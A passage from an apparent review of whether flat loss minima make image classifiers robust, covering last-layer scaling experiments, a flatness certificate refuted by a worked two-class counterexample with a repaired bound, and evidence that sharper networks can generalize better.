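In another experiment, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 after training. They used a weak attack that left the original ResNet-18 with 90.3% accuracy. With larger factors, the loss stayed nearly flat along the attack's path before rising sharply. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change any decision, so the smallest input change that alters the predicted class stays the same size. They also prove that a broad family of sharpness measures falls to zero on correctly classified examples as the multiplier grows. A classifier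 can therefore have an almost perfectly flat loss around its training images without gaining any resistance to attacks that change its decisions.

### A flatness certificate and its counterexample

Walter and colleagues also tried to prove that flatness guarantees at most a small rise in the loss within some distance of each training example. Suppose the layers before the last one enlarge any input change by at most a factor L, and their output h has length at least r. An input change Δx then changes h by at most a fraction L‖Δx‖/r of its length. A change of the same relative size in the last layer's weights can have the same effect on the network's output, by the identity that Petzka and colleagues used for relative flatness.

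A Taylor expansion in those weights bounds the rise in the loss by a sum of three terms:

- a first-order term, (L‖Δx‖/r)‖W‖‖∇_W ℓ‖, where ℓ is the loss on this example;
- a second-order term, (L²‖Δx‖²/2r²)κ;
- a remainder proportional to ‖Δx‖³.

The derivation drops the first-order term at a minimum of the loss. The certified radius is then found by choosing a tolerated rise in the loss and solving for the largest distance allowed.

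*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this step is invalid. At a minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples sum to zero, but each one can be nonzero. With cross-entropy and a nonzero h, no example's gradient can be zero at finite weights, because no probability reaches exactly 1.

Opazo's counterexample has two classes, one input number x and no hidden layers. The scores of classes 0 and 1 are w₀x and w₁x. All three training examples have x = 1. Two have the label 1 and one has the label 0. With β = w₁ − w₀, the average loss is

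(2/3) ln(1 + e^(−β)) + (1/3) ln(1 + e^β).

Its derivative is p₁ − 2/3, where p₁ is the predicted probability of class 1, so the minimum is at p₁ = 2/3. The weights w₀ = 0 and w₁ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693 achieve this. At this minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to β is −1/3 for each example with label 1 and 2/3 for the example with label 0. These derivatives add up to zero, although none of them is zero.

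When x changes from 1 to 0.99 for an example with label 1, the loss rises from ln(1 + 2^(−1)) to ln(1 + 2^(−0.99)), an increase of 0.00232. This is over 210 times the increase of 0.000011 that the certificate allows. Nearly all of it comes from the omitted first-order term, which is 0.01 × (ln 2)/3 = 0.00231.

A larger constant in the certificate wouldn't fix the problem. Each time the input change shrinks tenfold, the true increase in loss shrinks about tenfold but the certificate's second-order term shrinks a hundredfold, so the certificate underestimates the increase by a larger factor. If the tolerated rise is 0.0001, the certificate gives a radius of 0.030, yet the change of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

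Opazo's repaired bound restores the first-order term. Let g be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to h, and let D be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For any change Δh in the vector entering the last layer, the loss rises by at most

‖g‖‖Δh‖ + (D²/8)‖Δh‖².

The second term comes from a bound on the curvature that holds everywhere. Along any unit direction, the curvature is the variance of the class weights' components in that direction, with classes drawn from the predicted probabilities. Those components span at most D, and a variance can't exceed a quarter of the squared range, so the curvature is at most D²/4. The Taylor expansion halves this to D²/8.

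In the counterexample, ‖g‖ = 0.231 and D = 0.693. The repaired bound is 0.0023165, just above the true increase of 0.0023158. For a tolerated increase of 0.0001, the certified radius is 0.00043, about 70 times smaller than the radius originally claimed.

Opazo also tested five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images and moving h in the direction of its loss gradient. When h moved by 0.1% of its length, the omitted term was typically 10.6 times the second-order term. When the tolerated rise was 0.10, a radius based only on curvature allowed a larger rise for 24% of network-image pairs. The repaired bound held in every test. It was typically 4% above the true rise for the smallest changes, but 38 times the true rise for changes of 1%.

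The repaired bound depends on the loss gradient for the individual example and on the distances between the class weights, not on flatness at the minimum. Turning it into a guarantee for images also requires the factor L, which products of layer norms usually overestimate enormously in deep networks. The repair also removes another defect of the original measure κ. Adding the same vector to every class's weights can make κ arbitrarily large without changing any of the probabilities.

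The counterexample doesn't affect Ma and Ying's argument, because they assume squared error and a perfect fit. Each example's error is then zero, so its loss gradient is zero too.

### Sharper networks that are more robust

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, question the preference for flat minima more broadly. They trained ResNet, VGG and vision transformer classifiers on CIFAR and TinyImageNet, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, and used the same random seeds for the networks they compared. They measured sharpness in three ways, two of which were designed not to change when neighboring layers are rescaled.

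Networks trained with these methods were often sharper than the plain ones, yet they also often had better accuracy on new data, confidence that better matched their accuracy, and greater robustness to changed images. However, among plain networks, flatter minima went with smaller gaps between training and test performance. This relationship did not hold among networks trained with both augmentation and SAM.

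Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. They support this with a simpler experiment in which moving two classes closer together made the networks' minima sharper, even though the networks could still classify every new example correctly.

A one-dimensional classifier with score w(x − t) shows why. The threshold t is halfway between two classes. If the classes lie at −1 and 1, w = 1 gives them scores of −1 and 1. If they lie at −0.1 and 0.1, the same scores require w = 10, and an error of 0.05 in t changes the score by 0.5 instead of 0.05. No choice of w and t can give the same scores with less sensitivity to t, because classes that are closer together need a steeper function.

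These results are strong evidence against treating flatness as a general sign of robustness, but they don't show that sharpness helps. The robustness test used average-case changes to the images rather than deliberate attacks, so it doesn't contradict the correlation Stutz and colleagues found. Differences in confidence might also explain the results, because all three sharpness measures depend on the loss or its derivatives, which shrink as a classifier becomes more confident in its training labels. Weight decay and augmentation usually make networks less confident, so they could raise measured sharpness even if the scores became less sensitive to the weights. The first-layer link concerns the gradients of the outputs, which can be small even when the loss looks sharp by these measures.
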